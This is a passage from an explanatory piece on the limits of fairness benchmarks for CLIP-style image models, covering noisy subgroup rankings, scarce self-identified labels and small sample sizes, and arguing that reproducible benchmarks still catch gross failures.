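Cropped faces leave out the uniforms, tools and backgrounds that a search for a profession depends on. The kind of picture also affects which model looks fairest. *From Global to Local* sorted photographs into groups by content and compared 29 CLIP models on each group. The models' gender-bias ranking on all the photographs had a correlation of 0.59 with their ranking on watermarked pictures, but −0.01 with their ranking on sports pictures and −0.12 on pictures of guitars. Some groups may have contained little more than 100 pictures, so noise probably explains part of the disagreement.

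Labels limit the tests too. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues avoided FairFace partly because it has no self-identified labels, and used the Chicago Face Database, in which people state their own race and gender. That database has only 597 original portraits, all of men or women from four racial groups. Casual Conversations gives participants more options for describing their gender. Using it, Hazirbas and colleagues found that CLIP gave harmful labels to 39.8% of non-binary people, between its rates for women and men. With BLIP-2, the rate for non-binary people was 46.1%, slightly higher than for women or men. Because there were few transgender and non-binary participants, the researchers had to combine them, so we can learn little about each group from these rates.

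Combining attributes leaves few images for each combination. FairFace's genders, races and age bands make 126 combinations, and its validation set has 10,954 faces, an average of about 87 per combination. If the true error rate for one combination is 10%, an estimate from 87 faces has a standard error of 3.2 points. Differences of a few points between, say, older Black women and older White women would be indistinguishable from chance.

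Some harms don't involve pictures of people. Ali and colleagues give the example of a search for "a beautiful building" that returns churches and leaves out the buildings of other religions. They didn't test for this because there were no suitable labels.

### Why the benchmarks are still worth running

A fixed set of pictures and queries lets other people check a result. Bakker and colleagues could test FairCLIP's claims because the data and code were public, which also let them discover that the code had used the test set to choose a model. A study based on interviews with users might reveal harms that no benchmark covers, but it would be much harder to repeat.

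Benchmarks also take little computing time, so a company can run one every time it changes a model. Bakker and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor for all their FairFace experiments, including training, compared with 979 hours for the eye scans.

Bias benchmarks are most useful for catching gross failures, such as the large skin-tone gap in harmful labels that Hazirbas and colleagues found. A failure that large doesn't depend on the choice of reference share or on a few noisy labels. A good score is weaker evidence, because an edit can produce one by making results worse for everyone.

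Testing for the kind of erasure in the doctor example would take little extra work. An archive that already measures MaxSkew has pictures with group labels, so it only needs to rerun each query with each group named and count how many results match.
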